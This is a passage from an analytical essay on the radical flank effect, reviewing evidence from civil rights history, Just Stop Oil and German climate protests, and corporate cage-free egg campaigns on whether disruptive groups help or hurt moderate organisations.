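| Moderates beside a peaceful group | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Moderates beside a violent group | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Violent group beside another violent group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Violent group beside moderates | 1.86 | 1.91 |

All four differences are in the direction that contrast predicts, but only the moderates' gain in Britain and the violent group's loss in America are statistically significant. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the stories' background may explain why. The American article said that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics. This could have linked the moderates to the radicals in readers' minds, although a public split could equally have emphasized the difference between them. Chance could also account for much of the gap between the two estimates of the moderates' gain, which is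 only about twice its standard error.

The British result poses a problem for the four-step account, because support for the moderates rose even though they did not look less radical. People rated them as slightly *more* extreme beside a violent group than beside a peaceful one (2.32 against 2.08), so on that measure there was a little guilt by association. In the American experiment, the rating of the moderates' extremity did not change significantly.

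Dasch and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require that step. People readily divide others into "us" and "them" and favour their own side, even when the division is as trivial as which paintings they prefer. A reader who sees one peaceful and one violent group may side with the peaceful one without changing their opinion of how radical it is. Identification with the British moderates rose by 0.31 standard deviations and accounted for nearly half of their gain in support.

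If that is right, moderates need the public to distinguish them from radicals and prefer them, but they may not need to look milder than they already do.

The gain may also be limited to people who already care about the issue. Among Americans with strong environmental sympathies, the moderates gained about half a point from appearing alongside a violent group, while among the least sympathetic they gained nothing. The difference between those two results was not significant (P = 0.107), so it is only suggestive. The British sample had too few unsympathetic participants to test the idea, with fewer than 7 percent scoring at or below the midpoint on environmental sympathy.

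Dasch and colleagues adjusted each person's rating of one group for that person's rating of the other, and found a gain for the moderates and a loss for the radicals in both countries. But the violence in the story had also changed the ratings used for the adjustment, so the adjusted figures describe how far apart people placed the two groups and do not show whether the moderates gained any support in absolute terms.

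### The Stanford student replication

Sebastian Kane's replication was a student project at Stanford University. In an October 2025 draft, he planned to repeat the American experiment, but he could not afford the roughly 600 people per group needed to detect its small effect, so he switched to the British one. The choice is understandable, but the largest published effects, which are the cheapest to test, are also the most likely to be exaggerated.

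The final report, from December 2025, found no significant difference in support for the moderates or in identification with them. The story did convey to the 127 American participants that the violent group was violent. Kane lists several possible reasons for the null result besides the small sample. Only 27 percent of his participants were conservative, compared with 48 percent in the British experiment, and those who read about two peaceful groups were more likely to have degrees. Most participants also ticked only one answer on comprehension questions that had two correct ones, so some may not have been paying close attention.

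The average gain for the moderates across Kane's experiment and the four earlier ones, weighted by size, is about 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.14 without the British experiment. None of the five found that the moderates lost support. The average leaves out the survey experiment on 8,001 French citizens described earlier, which found no evidence of a gain and would presumably lower the average.

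## Money, crisis and concessions in the civil rights movement

Besides public support, moderate organisations need income and need people in power to agree to their demands. Researchers have argued that radicals in the American civil rights movement helped moderates get both, through two different mechanisms.

The first mechanism works through funders. A donor who has ignored a cause sees militants on television and starts to worry about where the movement is heading. Giving to the moderates now seems like a way to support reform and keep people away from the militants. The second mechanism works through the authorities. Disorder costs a city money and may turn voters against its politicians, so they look for someone to settle with and prefer the most acceptable negotiator available.

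That negotiator also has to be able to end the disorder. In the invented river case, the council might gladly sign a deal with Friends of the River, but only Shut It Down's members can unchain themselves from the gates. The deal is worth making for the council if Shut It Down accepts it, or if enough of its supporters go home after getting part of what they wanted.

### Haines's income figures

Haines tested the first mechanism in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, using the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970. He placed the National Urban League, which worked mainly on jobs and social services, at the moderate end, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which relied on lawsuits and lobbying. The Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a law office that had separated from the NAACP, and the Southern Regional Council, a research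 body of southern liberals, came next. The three most radical were Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

Haines counted money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, clubs and government. According to Morgan, the moderates' income generally rose from 1957 on, the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s, and SNCC and CORE received less after 1965. Haines concluded that Black militancy had brought in new donors and improved the moderates' finances.

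Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 percent of the income figures, partly because SCLC and CORE would not release their full accounts. The records of the moderate groups, whose income he was trying to explain, were much fuller, so the rise in their income is better established than the fall in the radicals' income. Morgan also points out that the Nation of Islam and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is part of Haines's argument, are missing from the income data.

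The Urban League seems to account for much of the growth. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, charts Haines's figures with and without the League. The scale runs to $16 million with it and only $3.5 million without it. The League was the most moderate of the seven, so its growth fits Haines's argument. However, it also ran job training programmes with federal money, and a government contract to train workers is different from a gift from a frightened donor.

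Protest may have brought in some of that federal money too. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports a study of the War on Poverty, President Lyndon Johnson's package of social programmes. Counties with civil rights activity received almost 50 percent more of this money than counties without it, and those with more activity tended to receive more. This suggests that activism increased funding, but activists may also have been good at applying for grants, and the comparison does not separate radical from moderate activism.

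### Alarm or control

In 1986, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested an older theory that outside money and professional staff had caused much of the activism of the 1960s. They compared newspaper records of protests with the timing of grants. *Organizational Issues* reports that they found the money followed the protests. Funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had subsided.

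This sequence supports Haines, because donors who gave out of alarm would be expected to stop when the alarm passed. But the recession that began in late 1973 could also have reduced giving. Some of the earlier growth might have happened without any militants. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an article critical of the big foundations, cites research in which Jenkins and Abigail Halcli found that philanthropy for social movements had been growing steadily since the early 1950s.

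Jenkins and Eckert also found that funders favoured the moderates, especially after the mid-1960s, and "channeled" the organisations they funded in a more moderate direction. A moderate group could therefore gain money while losing some of its freedom to choose its own aims, and Haines's measure would record only the money.

The Ford Foundation's behaviour fits this pattern. According to Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement*, most of Ford's early support for work on race went through separate funds it had set up in the 1950s, one of which paid for research on school segregation. By the late 1960s Ford was funding such work directly, and the Rockefeller Archive Center finds that these grants favoured established organisations working in education and law.

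Some attempts to steer the movement were open. In June 1961, Attorney General Robert Kennedy met with some of the Freedom Riders, activists who had ridden interracial buses through the South, and encouraged them to register voters instead, with the promise of foundation money. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* treats the meeting as an example of how philanthropists influenced SNCC. Kennedy may have hoped for a quieter movement, but white Mississippians attacked the registration workers, and SNCC grew more militant over the next few years.

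Funders influenced the NAACP long before the movement had a militant flank. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in the 1920s, helped move the organisation's agenda away from lynching and mob violence and towards education. Donors can evidently redirect a moderate organisation for their own reasons, so a change in such an organisation's programme during the 1960s does not by itself prove that its donors were responding to radicals.

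Rodriguez, in *The Political Logic of the Non-Profit Industrial Complex*, discusses Robert Allen's argument that liberal foundations made it easier for the state to repress the movement's radicals by courting its moderates. Marshall (2015), in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, argues that the foundations promoted gradual reform to protect the wealthy interests behind them.

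The pattern of grants can't show what motivated the funders, because a funder who wanted reform and a funder who wanted control would both have given to the moderates. But Jenkins and Eckert found that some funders gave to known militants, apparently intending to support them, and that the money did not seem to distract the movement from the Black Power agenda. Both findings count against the strongest version of the claim.

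### Birmingham, 1963

The second mechanism, in which authorities settle to end a crisis, is easiest to see in Birmingham, Alabama. King's SCLC went there in April 1963 at the invitation of Fred Shuttlesworth, a local minister who had fought segregation for years. They organised lunch-counter sit-ins, marches and a boycott of downtown shops just before Easter. They wanted the shops to desegregate their facilities and hire Black staff.

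Not much happened in the first few weeks. A judge banned the demonstrations, and on 12 April King marched anyway and went to jail. Eight white clergymen, who thought of themselves as moderates, published a statement calling the protests unwise and untimely. The campaign was running short of adults willing to be arrested, so on 2 May the organisers sent out more than a thousand schoolchildren. The police arrested hundreds of them. The next day Eugene "Bull" Connor, the city's commissioner of public safety, ordered the use of fire hoses and police dogs, and people around the world saw the pictures.

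The jails filled, and white business leaders, who were losing trade to the boycott and the disorder, began to negotiate seriously. Burke Marshall of the Justice Department mediated, and on 10 May the two sides announced an agreement to desegregate lunch counters, fitting rooms and toilets in stages, and to hire and promote some Black workers. Several unions put up bail money for the prisoners. On the night of 11 May, bombs went off at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King had been staying, and some Black residents rioted. President John F. Kennedy moved troops to bases nearby.

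In the polls that Omar Wasow compares, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem also rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. Kennedy announced his civil rights bill on 11 June. According to *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a report by the philanthropy monitor NCRP, there had been no sign as late as 1959 that Congress would pass a serious civil rights law. Southern committee chairmen usually killed such bills before a vote, and southern senators could filibuster any that got past them.

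### Who the radicals were

In Birmingham, the radical flank was King's nonviolent campaign. Its tactics set it apart from the NAACP, which fought segregation mainly in court, though Alabama officials would not tolerate even the NAACP and had kept it from operating in the state since 1956. The city's business leaders settled with SCLC and a committee of local Black leaders. They could not have settled with the NAACP instead, because only SCLC and Shuttlesworth could call off the marches.

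At the city level, the Birmingham campaign is mainly evidence that disruption can win concessions for the people who carry it out. It looks more like a radical flank effect in Congress, where the NAACP had been asking for civil rights laws for decades. Morgan explains that Haines counted the laws of 1964 and 1965 as gains for the moderates because officials facing a crisis had granted the older, milder demands of the NAACP and the Urban League.

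King saw that he could be either the radical or the moderate, depending on whom he was compared with. In his letter from the Birmingham jail, he said he stood between Black complacency and the bitterness of Black nationalists, and he warned that if white people rejected his kind of protest, millions of Black people would turn to nationalism. Most of the white clergy he was addressing would have called him an extremist, but he presented himself to them as the moderate alternative to Black nationalism.

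It is hard to know how much the fear of something worse contributed. Kennedy had seen police attack nonviolent children, but he had also seen a riot, and in his June speech he warned that protests in the streets threatened violence. The order of events limits what later rioting could have achieved. Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964, two weeks before the Harlem riot, and the Voting Rights Act on 6 August 1965, five days before the much larger Watts riot in Los Angeles.

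The Black Panthers can't have contributed to either law, because they formed only in October 1966. Morgan nevertheless names them among the groups whose actual or threatened violence Haines thought had helped to produce this legislation. *Harmony in Discord*, an undergraduate thesis by Rooney (2024), tests the flank effect by comparing the NAACP with the Panthers from 1954 to 1970, although the Panthers didn't exist for most of that period. The movement's best-known victories therefore provide a good deal of evidence about a disruptive, nonviolent flank but much less about a violent one.

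Chenoweth and Schock cite scholars who argue that militant Black Power activists made the public more accepting of nonviolent action and of integration. If these scholars are right, the tactics that had made King look extreme in 1963 came to seem moderate a few years later, partly because people now compared him with the militants.

### Violent protest and the vote

Riots became much more common after 1964. In 2020, Wasow published estimates of how they affected presidential elections. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election with similar counties further away. He focused on counties that were at least 90 percent white, where the result is a fair guide to how white people voted. He used the Democratic vote share as a rough measure of support for Black interests.

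Wasow also examined the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on 4 April 1968. He used rainfall as a natural experiment because riots might have broken out in places that were already turning against the Democrats.

| Counties near | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Up about 1.6 points |
| Violent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
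| Violent protests of April 1968, simple comparison | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Violent protests of April 1968, using rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

Rain in the days before the assassination did not predict the November vote, and neither did rain later in April, when there were few protests. This makes it less likely that the result reflects a general difference between wet and dry counties. However, the rainfall estimates are three to five times as large as those from the simple comparison. Rain falls on whole regions, so hundreds of counties may have shared only a handful of weather systems, and a political trend in one of those regions could distort the result.

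The election was close enough that even an effect at the low end of the estimates could have changed the result. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the April riots, adding about two points to the Democratic share in the affected counties. Hubert Humphrey, who actually lost to Richard Nixon, won in about 75 percent of the simulations. Humphrey had been a leading sponsor of the Civil Rights Act, while Nixon campaigned on law and order.

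These results are evidence against the view that riots helped the movement's political allies, but they are compatible with Haines's income figures. Wasow accepts that violence may have persuaded elites to spend more on social programmes while also increasing public support for repression. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, passed a week after the assassination, banned housing discrimination and included an anti-riot provision.

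### Los Angeles, 1992

Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found a different response to a later riot. On 29 April 1992, a jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Over the following days, 54 people died in the violence, which caused more than $1 billion in damage. Five weeks later, Californians voted on whether to borrow money for public schools and, separately, for universities. They had voted on a similar pair of measures in June 1990.

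Enos and colleagues expected the riot to affect votes on public schools, which many people associated with the needs of poor Black neighbourhoods, but not votes on universities. They therefore measured how support for the school measure had changed since 1990 and subtracted the change in support for the university measure. In the area around the riot, the difference was 4.9 percentage points in favour of schools. They estimated it at 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. The difference was close to zero in California as a whole, and within the Los Angeles area, the shift was larger nearer to where the riot began.

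Much of the change probably came from new voters. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the area registered to vote, up from 5,579 the week before. Officials had extended the registration deadline because of the riot, so some of these people were just registering late, but the surge was unusually large even for a deadline week. The new registrants were also more likely to be Black and to register as Democrats. A survey already under way found no change in Black residents' views on education spending, which suggests that the riot led people to vote but didn't change their views.

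Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. The voters in Wasow's study were mostly white and chose a president after years of unrest, in which more than 750 Black-led protests had turned violent. The voters in Los Angeles included many who shared the rioters' grievances, and they were voting on local schools after a single riot. Someone who thinks neglected schools helped cause a riot can vote to support the schools and still want a tougher president.

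The racial make-up of the electorate can't explain the whole difference, since white voters in Los Angeles also became more supportive of the schools. Times had also changed, and Enos told Blei that the riots of the 1960s happened near the century's peak of racial tension and did far more damage than recent ones, which makes them hard to compare. The Los Angeles study can't separate the effect of the riot from that of the verdict, though the shift was concentrated near the riot, which suggests that news coverage alone did not cause it.

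Neither study measured what happened to a moderate organisation, so neither is direct evidence of a radical flank effect.

### The break with Black Power

Moderate leaders in 1966 feared the kind of backlash that Wasow later estimated. That June, Stokely Carmichael, the new chairman of SNCC, took up the slogan "Black Power" on a march through Mississippi. CORE endorsed it the following month. Supporters took the slogan to mean that Black people should build their own institutions and political strength without depending on white goodwill, and many also defended the right to meet violence with violence.

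Roy Wilkins, the head of the NAACP, called the slogan "the father of hatred and the mother of violence" at his organisation's convention in July. In October he joined Whitney Young of the Urban League, the organiser Bayard Rustin and other leaders in a newspaper advertisement that rejected violence and restated their commitment to integration and the democratic process. King also disliked the slogan, but he did not sign the advertisement and avoided denouncing the people who used the slogan.

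*Waves of Contention* argues that moderates benefit from distancing themselves from radicals after a movement has won concessions or passed its peak, provided that the state is not repressing it. If this is right, the timing was favourable for a break. Congress had already passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, Ford and other foundations were looking for groups to fund, and Wilkins and Young had clearly sided against the radicals.

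Haines's figures show the moderates' income still growing in the late 1960s, while SNCC and CORE declined. But the moderates' income had been rising since 1957, so the disavowals may explain little of the growth after 1966. Donors also had other reasons to leave SNCC. It came out against the Vietnam War in January 1966 and voted to exclude its white members that December, and annual totals can't separate the effects of these decisions from those of what Wilkins said.

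SCLC would make the most useful comparison, because King criticised the slogan without breaking with its supporters. If its income had held up as well as the NAACP's, that would suggest the public denunciations made little difference to donors. But SCLC was one of the two organisations that withheld their full accounts, and King's opposition to the war from 1967 would complicate the comparison even with complete figures.

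## News attention and disruptive climate protest

The photographs from Birmingham helped make civil rights the most urgent issue in American politics within a few months. Climate groups in Europe have recently tried to use news coverage to draw similar attention to their cause, with far fewer people.

Disruptive climate protests could affect moderates in three steps. A blockade gets reporters to cover a subject they had been ignoring. The reporters then write mainly about either the blockade or the demand behind it. Finally, readers judge the whole movement, including groups that had nothing to do with the blockade, by what they have read.

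Suppose the local paper in the invented river town has ignored the Friends of the River petition but sends a reporter to the protest at the factory gates. If her story explains what the plant discharges and quotes Friends of the River on how to limit it, the moderates get publicity that their petition had not brought them. If she writes instead about a lorry driver who missed his daughter's birthday, readers learn nothing about the river and may think worse of anyone who brings it up. The paper may also have no room for the petition that week.

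### Just Stop Oil in the newspapers

Just Stop Oil started in 2022. Its main demand was that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked roads, threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and interrupted sports events. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted the group's mentions in British newspapers over three years and examined how reporters wrote about it.

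Just Stop Oil got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, an older group that had moved away from disruption. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a march in London that drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest Just Stop Oil protest. Much smaller Just Stop Oil actions that month still got more newspaper coverage. This is a good argument for disruption if a group only wants coverage for itself, but it is less encouraging for moderates, who can organise a huge crowd and still get less attention. Nobody knows whether the march would have received more coverage if Just Stop Oil had not protested that month.

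Most of the coverage was about the disruption. In a news database, the most common subject label on articles mentioning the group was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Tennis came up almost as often as climate change, because protesters had interrupted Wimbledon. The interruption did bring climate change to some new readers. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned it, compared with a monthly average of 157.

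The *Daily Mail* wrote about the group more than any other paper did, and used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of those articles. It was much kinder to people who sawed down the cameras that enforce London's vehicle emissions charge, calling them "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoting members of the public who thought they were heroes. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the paper objected more to climate protest itself than to lawbreaking. If so, a more law-abiding radical flank might not have received much better coverage for the movement in the *Mail*.

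Even sympathetic newspapers mostly stopped explaining what the group wanted. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned it stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did. Across all papers, the share of articles quoting an activist roughly halved between those two months. In July 2023 Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people online about the group. Although 83 percent had heard of it, only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy that it wanted to stop new fossil fuel production rather than end all fossil fuel use at once. The group's name probably encouraged that mistake. The sample was not nationally representative, but the result is so lopsided that a better sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

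The choice of target may explain part of the change. In April 2022 Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots, and a reporter can hardly describe that without mentioning oil, while the link between oil and a tennis match needs explaining. Climate Matters also advises activists that reporters are more likely to cover the substance when people see a protest as legitimate. But the group was also new in April 2022, and reporters have to explain who a new group is. A comparison of two months can't separate these explanations.

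### The argument over oil and gas licences

When Just Stop Oil announced that it was ending its campaign, its member Hannah Hunt claimed that the group had made fossil fuel licensing front-page news, according to *Just Stop Oil to hang up the hi vis*. Article counts give this claim some support. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in mentions of Just Stop Oil. Coverage of licences often lagged slightly behind coverage of the group that year, as it would if the protests had drawn attention to the issue.

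However, in the months when mentions of Just Stop Oil were highest, coverage of licences did not rise to match. Britain's two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer. The Conservative government wanted new licences, and the opposition Labour Party had promised to end them. This dispute would have produced many articles even without the protests.

The Conservatives themselves brought Just Stop Oil into this argument. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the press emphasized that Dale Vince, a green energy businessman, had given money to both Labour and the group. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, and his finance spokeswoman, Rachel Reeves, called the group "pathetic". Labour was in the position of a moderate ally, since it shared the group's policy but rejected its methods.

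In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again by about as much as in May 2023. Most of the change came from people who had voted Conservative in 2019, so Berglund and colleagues think the government persuaded them, particularly by arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas to avoid depending on Russia. They doubt that the protests contributed much, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding.

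That is plausible, but it doesn't fully absolve the group. A Conservative voter who has never heard the demand can still turn against a policy because a minister says it belongs to Just Stop Oil. In a poll that Berglund and colleagues commissioned that summer, only 4 percent of Conservative voters viewed the group favourably, so ministers had reason to link a policy to it. Concern about climate change stayed high, with 82 percent of all respondents calling it an important issue.

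### Friends of the Earth and the M25 blockades

The panel survey of November 2022 measures support for a moderate organisation, which the newspaper counts don't. That month Just Stop Oil's supporters climbed the gantries over the M25, often one or two at a time, and stopped traffic. According to The Drop's *Just Stop Oil stops protests on M25* (2022), police charged 58 people over four days of protest.

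Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the survey in an academic journal in 2024. The averages below are from an earlier write-up by Social Change Lab.

| Average answer | Before the blockades | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

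The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The study had no control group, so the researchers relied on the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and attitudes toward Friends of the Earth. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by about 0.09 points and identification with it by about 0.14.

These figures put a rough limit on the effect of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if its association with support were entirely causal, it would explain only 0.21 × 0.09, or about 0.02, of the 0.06-point gain in support for Friends of the Earth. The other two-thirds must have had another cause, and the COP27 climate summit is the obvious candidate. Support for climate policies rose much more, by 0.21 points, and Social Change Lab attributes that rise largely to the summit.

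The measure of awareness is also unreliable. About 60 percent of respondents said they had heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up. If people overclaim at random, this would only add noise, and the true link could be stronger than the measured one. But summit coverage may have made some people keener both to seem informed about the environment and to endorse an environmental charity, which would create a link even if the M25 protests had no effect.

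Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater willingness to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events. Social Change Lab saw more willingness to act after the oil depot blockades of April 2022, and suggests that the public may have found the M25 protests less legitimate. There were also weak signs of polarisation in November. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, support for climate policies tended to fall among those who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth and rise among those who identified strongly with it, though this difference could easily be chance (P = 0.14).

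### Germany's two climate groups

Mayrhofer and colleagues followed coverage for much longer, so they could check whether any gain lasted. They compared coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation with coverage of Fridays for Future.

The odds that a news article would be more favourable to Fridays for Future were 20 percent higher for every ten additional articles in the previous 30 days if those ten were about Last Generation. This was true of both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Mayrhofer and colleagues attribute the difference to fatigue with heavy coverage of Fridays for Future, and suggest that a radical flank may protect moderates from such fatigue.

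Reader comments were more divided. Almost all of them came from two outlets, the left-leaning *Zeit* and the right-leaning *Welt*, so the researchers analysed only comments from those two.

| Ten more articles in the past 30 days about | Odds of a more favourable comment in *Zeit* | Odds of a more favourable comment in *Welt* |
|---|---|---|
| Fridays for Future | Down 10% | Up 4% |
| Last Generation | Up 7% | Down 5% |

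The changes are small. If 20 percent of comments were favourable, a 7 percent rise in the odds would raise that to about 21 percent. Because there was only one outlet on each side, the contrast might reflect the habits of two comment sections as much as the politics of left and right.

Mayrhofer and colleagues found no sign of a lasting benefit. In *Zeit*, the odds of a friendlier comment about Fridays for Future rose by 14 percent for every 100 articles about that group, but by only 7 percent for every 100 about Last Generation. They count this as a negative effect because coverage of the radicals raised the odds less than coverage of the moderates did. In *Welt*, comments grew less favourable as coverage of either group accumulated.

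The *Zeit* result is a loss for the moderates if articles about Last Generation replaced articles about Fridays for Future, but the moderates may have benefited if most of those articles were additional. The dataset contains 1,517 articles about Last Generation from its first 21 months of blockades, compared with 859 about Fridays for Future from more than five years.

The definition may also hide some harm. The odds of a *Welt* comment being more favourable to Fridays for Future fell by nearly 40 percent after Last Generation appeared. Mayrhofer and colleagues don't count this as a radical flank effect because they were looking for a change in the trend, and the trend stayed the same after the drop. A sudden fall that never reverses would still be a loss for a moderate organisation. Last Generation may not have caused the drop, though. The group first blocked a road in January 2022, a month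 before Russia invaded Ukraine and gave Germans a new reason to worry about energy.

The researchers had expected anger to drive the effect. Articles and comments about Last Generation were much angrier than those about Fridays for Future, but the relationship between anger in the coverage and later opinion did not differ between the two groups.

### Experiments with news stories

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes preliminary results from a randomised experiment. Vandeweerdt's team collected mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protests from the two years to October 2025 and selected 100, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who each read one of these articles with 649 who read none.

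Reading an article raised the share of people who named the environment as a top national problem by 13 points, from a baseline of 13 percent. Support for environmental policies rose by 3 points, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5. These changes appear to be in percentage points. Vandeweerdt suggests that some readers who rejected the label meant only that they were unlike the environmentalists in the article. The drop might still matter to moderate organisations, which recruit from people who call themselves environmentalists.

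The gain in attention is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just read about the environment are more likely to mention it. An article about a peaceful march might have had the same effect. The researchers also asked about the environment, not about any moderate group.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) compared disruption with a march. In the study, 2,856 Americans were given a newspaper story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part.

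People supported the activists less when the activists broke the law, but held the same views on drilling. The data were about eight times as likely if the form of protest made no difference to those views as if it did. The scientist's involvement had little effect on any outcome, including his own credibility, so organisations probably can't rely on respectable professionals to make civil disobedience popular.

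Participants could also pledge part of a possible $100 prize to an environmental organisation. Most of the choices were established groups such as the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth. People pledged slightly more after reading about the march than after reading about civil disobedience. This is only moderate evidence against Haines's argument that militancy brings in donations for moderates, but it involves real money.

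*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the French survey experiment described earlier, found that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, as well as willingness to join the movement. The more extreme the protest, the larger the losses. Some of the protesters it described damaged infrastructure, which may explain why it found a drop in policy support when Dablander and colleagues did not. The British articles were more varied than either experiment's stories, and many described activists receiving harsh punishments.

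### The licence ban and the prison sentences

Critics often called Just Stop Oil counterproductive without saying what they thought it had damaged. Berglund and colleagues consider four ways the protests could have done damage, by worsening either opinion or policy on either the group's demand or the movement itself. They use support for Net Zero, Britain's plan to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, to assess damage to the demand. The table summarises their conclusions.

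| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | No sign that the protests turned people against Net Zero | Most people dislike Just Stop Oil, but the effect on other climate groups is unclear |
| Public policy | Labour kept its Net Zero policies and banned new licences | Ministers used the group to justify new protest laws, so it was possibly counterproductive |

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would stop its protests at the end of April. In a statement published in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that its first demand "is now government policy" and called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. Labour did end new oil and gas licensing after winning the 2024 election, but E&E News' *Just Stop Oil calls it quits* points out that the party already shared that goal. Berglund and colleagues say no one can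 know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests. The licensing change met the group's demand, but it is weak evidence that the group's methods worked.

Just Stop Oil's members faced heavy legal penalties. AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* describes new offences of interfering with key national infrastructure, "locking on" (attaching oneself to something or someone to cause disruption) and tunnelling. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, to five years in prison for his part in the M25 disruption, and four others to four years each. These were the longest sentences a British court had imposed for nonviolent protest. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and two of the others to three.

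Just Stop Oil can't have created the demand for tougher laws by itself. In February 2022, before most people had heard of the group, 63 percent of the public already supported proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. But it may have made people more willing to accept long sentences. In a 2023 poll by Berglund and colleagues that asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest without mentioning Just Stop Oil, only 29 percent chose prison as the right punishment. A year later, when YouGov asked about the sentences Just Stop Oil members had received, a majority approved. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in more than the name. Police statistics show officers used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil, though the offences apply to anyone who uses the same tactics.

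## Pressure on companies and state repression in animal advocacy

Companies and governments can react to radicals long before the public forms an opinion of them. Animal advocates have seen companies settle with a milder group to escape a hostile one, and have seen governments pass new laws, much as Britain did during Just Stop Oil's campaign.

### Why a company settles

Campaigners call the hostile group the "bad cop" and the milder one the "good cop". Suppose the fertiliser plant in the invented river town could fit filters for £300,000. Its operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Shut It Down will blockade the gates again, which would cost £1 million, so the expected loss is £500,000. Friends of the River offers to endorse the plant if it fits the filters. The operator should accept if the deal would cut the chance of a blockade to 10 percent, because the filters and the remaining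 risk would then cost £400,000 together. If the chance would only fall to 30 percent, the total would be £600,000 and the operator should refuse.

Leaving aside the value of the endorsement, a company gains by settling when:

cost of the concession < fall in the chance of a campaign × damage the campaign would do

Thomas Lyon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, explains in *Resources* why companies doubt that a deal will end the pressure. Campaigners look for companies that seem willing to change, so a company that gives in once may attract further demands. He thinks a company must either keep conceding or build a reputation for never giving in.

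### Cage-free eggs

The best-known corporate campaign in animal advocacy asks food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It usually starts with a "good cop", a group that works with companies and can offer practical help, such as introductions to cage-free farmers. *Corporate campaigns work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Compassion in World Farming as an example because it works closely with the industry. The Humane Society of the United States also spent years in talks, and Fortune (2015) reported that it had worked with nearly 100 companies over a decade.

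If the company stalls, a "bad cop" group such as the Humane League threatens a public campaign. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, campaigners protest silently at the company's premises and make highly specific demands. The League organised five or six protests a month in the first half of 2017. Some advocates believe that the threat alone often works, without any protest.

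The company then publishes a pledge to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date, often 2025, and advocates take the pledge to its competitors. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, the Humane Society found the first company in each sector the hardest to persuade. After that, campaigners could show the others that a company could make the change and still make money.

From early 2015, these campaigns quickly won pledges from more than 200 American companies, including all of the 25 largest grocers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 70 percent of the country's non-organic hens, up from less than 5 percent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had given $3 million to four groups that ran the campaigns, including the Humane League and Compassion in World Farming.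 The good and bad cops thus shared a funder and a demand, which must have made it easier for a deal with one to satisfy the others.

The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* credits ballot measures, food culture and the internet as well as the campaigns. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that ten American states have restricted battery cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens in recent years, so some companies may have promised what the law was about to require anyway.

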